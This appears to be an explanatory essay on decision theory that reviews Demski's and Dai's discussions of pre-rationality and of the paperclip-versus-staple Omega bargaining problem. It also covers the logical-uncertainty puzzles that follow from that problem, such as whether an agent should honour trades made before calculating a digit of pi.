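In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski wondered whether we could drop the assumption that priors are the same in every state and express pre-rationality within the agent's own prior. The robot would then assign probabilities to coin B's effect on its prior, as it does to any other event, and wouldn't need an imagined earlier self. This approach can't supply the missing preference between the charities, because the robot's beliefs about how it got its values don't rank the values it might have had.

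Beliefs are also easier to compare between versions than values. If the two versions assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.5. But multiplying all the utilities of the version that supports the library by 10 would change the average of the two utility functions without changing that version's preferences. The pre-agent would need a further rule to decide how much each version's values count.

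### Paperclips and staples

Versions with different values may still be able to trade. Dai described an extreme case in *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty* (2012). You are an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega, an imaginary predictor, tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of π and found it to be odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given control to an agent that wants only staples, in a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

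You check the calculation, and the digit is indeed odd. The staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control. It points out that before either of you knew the digit, you would both have wanted to exchange control:

| | Digit is odd, and you have control | Digit is even, and the staple maximiser has control |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| Each gives control to the other | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

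If you give each kind of digit a probability of 0.5, keeping control produces 5 × 10⁹ paperclips on average, and exchanging it produces 5 × 10¹⁹. The staple maximiser expects the same gain in staples. In Dai's story, the digit decides which of two agents gets control, but the calculation would be the same if it decided which values a single agent had.

Unlike the bet between the two charities, this deal doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. Both agents can give odd and even digits the same probability and still want to exchange control. Neither has to adopt the other's values or think its own are mistaken. But each must be confident that the other would reciprocate, and Dai agreed that trading with an unknown program would be pointless.

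Once you know that the digit is odd, giving up control gets you no paperclips, and no universe with an even digit could have existed. One participant first argued that you should keep control, because you and the staple maximiser both know the digit and can use it in choosing a joint strategy, and the staple maximiser has nothing to offer you. Dai asked what you should do if, before you could calculate the digit, Omega offered to replace you with an agent that would later give up control. By the probabilities you had then, accepting would be much better. The participant changed his mind several times and finally said he was confused, and Dai said he was similarly confused.

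Another participant defended the exchange with a version of Omega's demand for $100 that uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit but has to write a program that can. Deciding whether the program should pay is like deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that gives both results a probability of 0.5 should accept the bet, so it should write a program that pays even after calculating that the digit is odd. He acknowledged that the argument might only show that it is strange to use probabilities for mathematical facts. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* also concludes that an agent that can't calculate the digit should pay in this game.

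Dai asked how far an agent should take this reasoning, and whether it should also honour the deal it would have made if it hadn't known the first digit of π, or even that 1 + 1 = 2. The answer depends on how much weight to give worlds where mathematics is different. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* considers building these weights into an agent from the start, as its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring". If a programmer chose them by tossing a coin, the agent would have another prior set by chance.

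A similar problem arises for a person with conflicting values. Suppose you care about both paperclips and staples, and combine the two concerns into one utility function before you know the digit. If you count paperclips and staples equally, you will make 10²⁰ staples when you learn that the digit is odd, as the exchange requires. But if you count a paperclip as worth a trillion staples, you will make 10¹⁰ paperclips instead.

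Dai worried that weights chosen in ignorance would probably turn out to be wrong, and considered keeping the two concerns separate until the facts were known. In the paperclip case, though, waiting can remove the chance to trade, because once the digit is known to be odd, the side of you that wants staples has nothing left to offer the side that wants paperclips.
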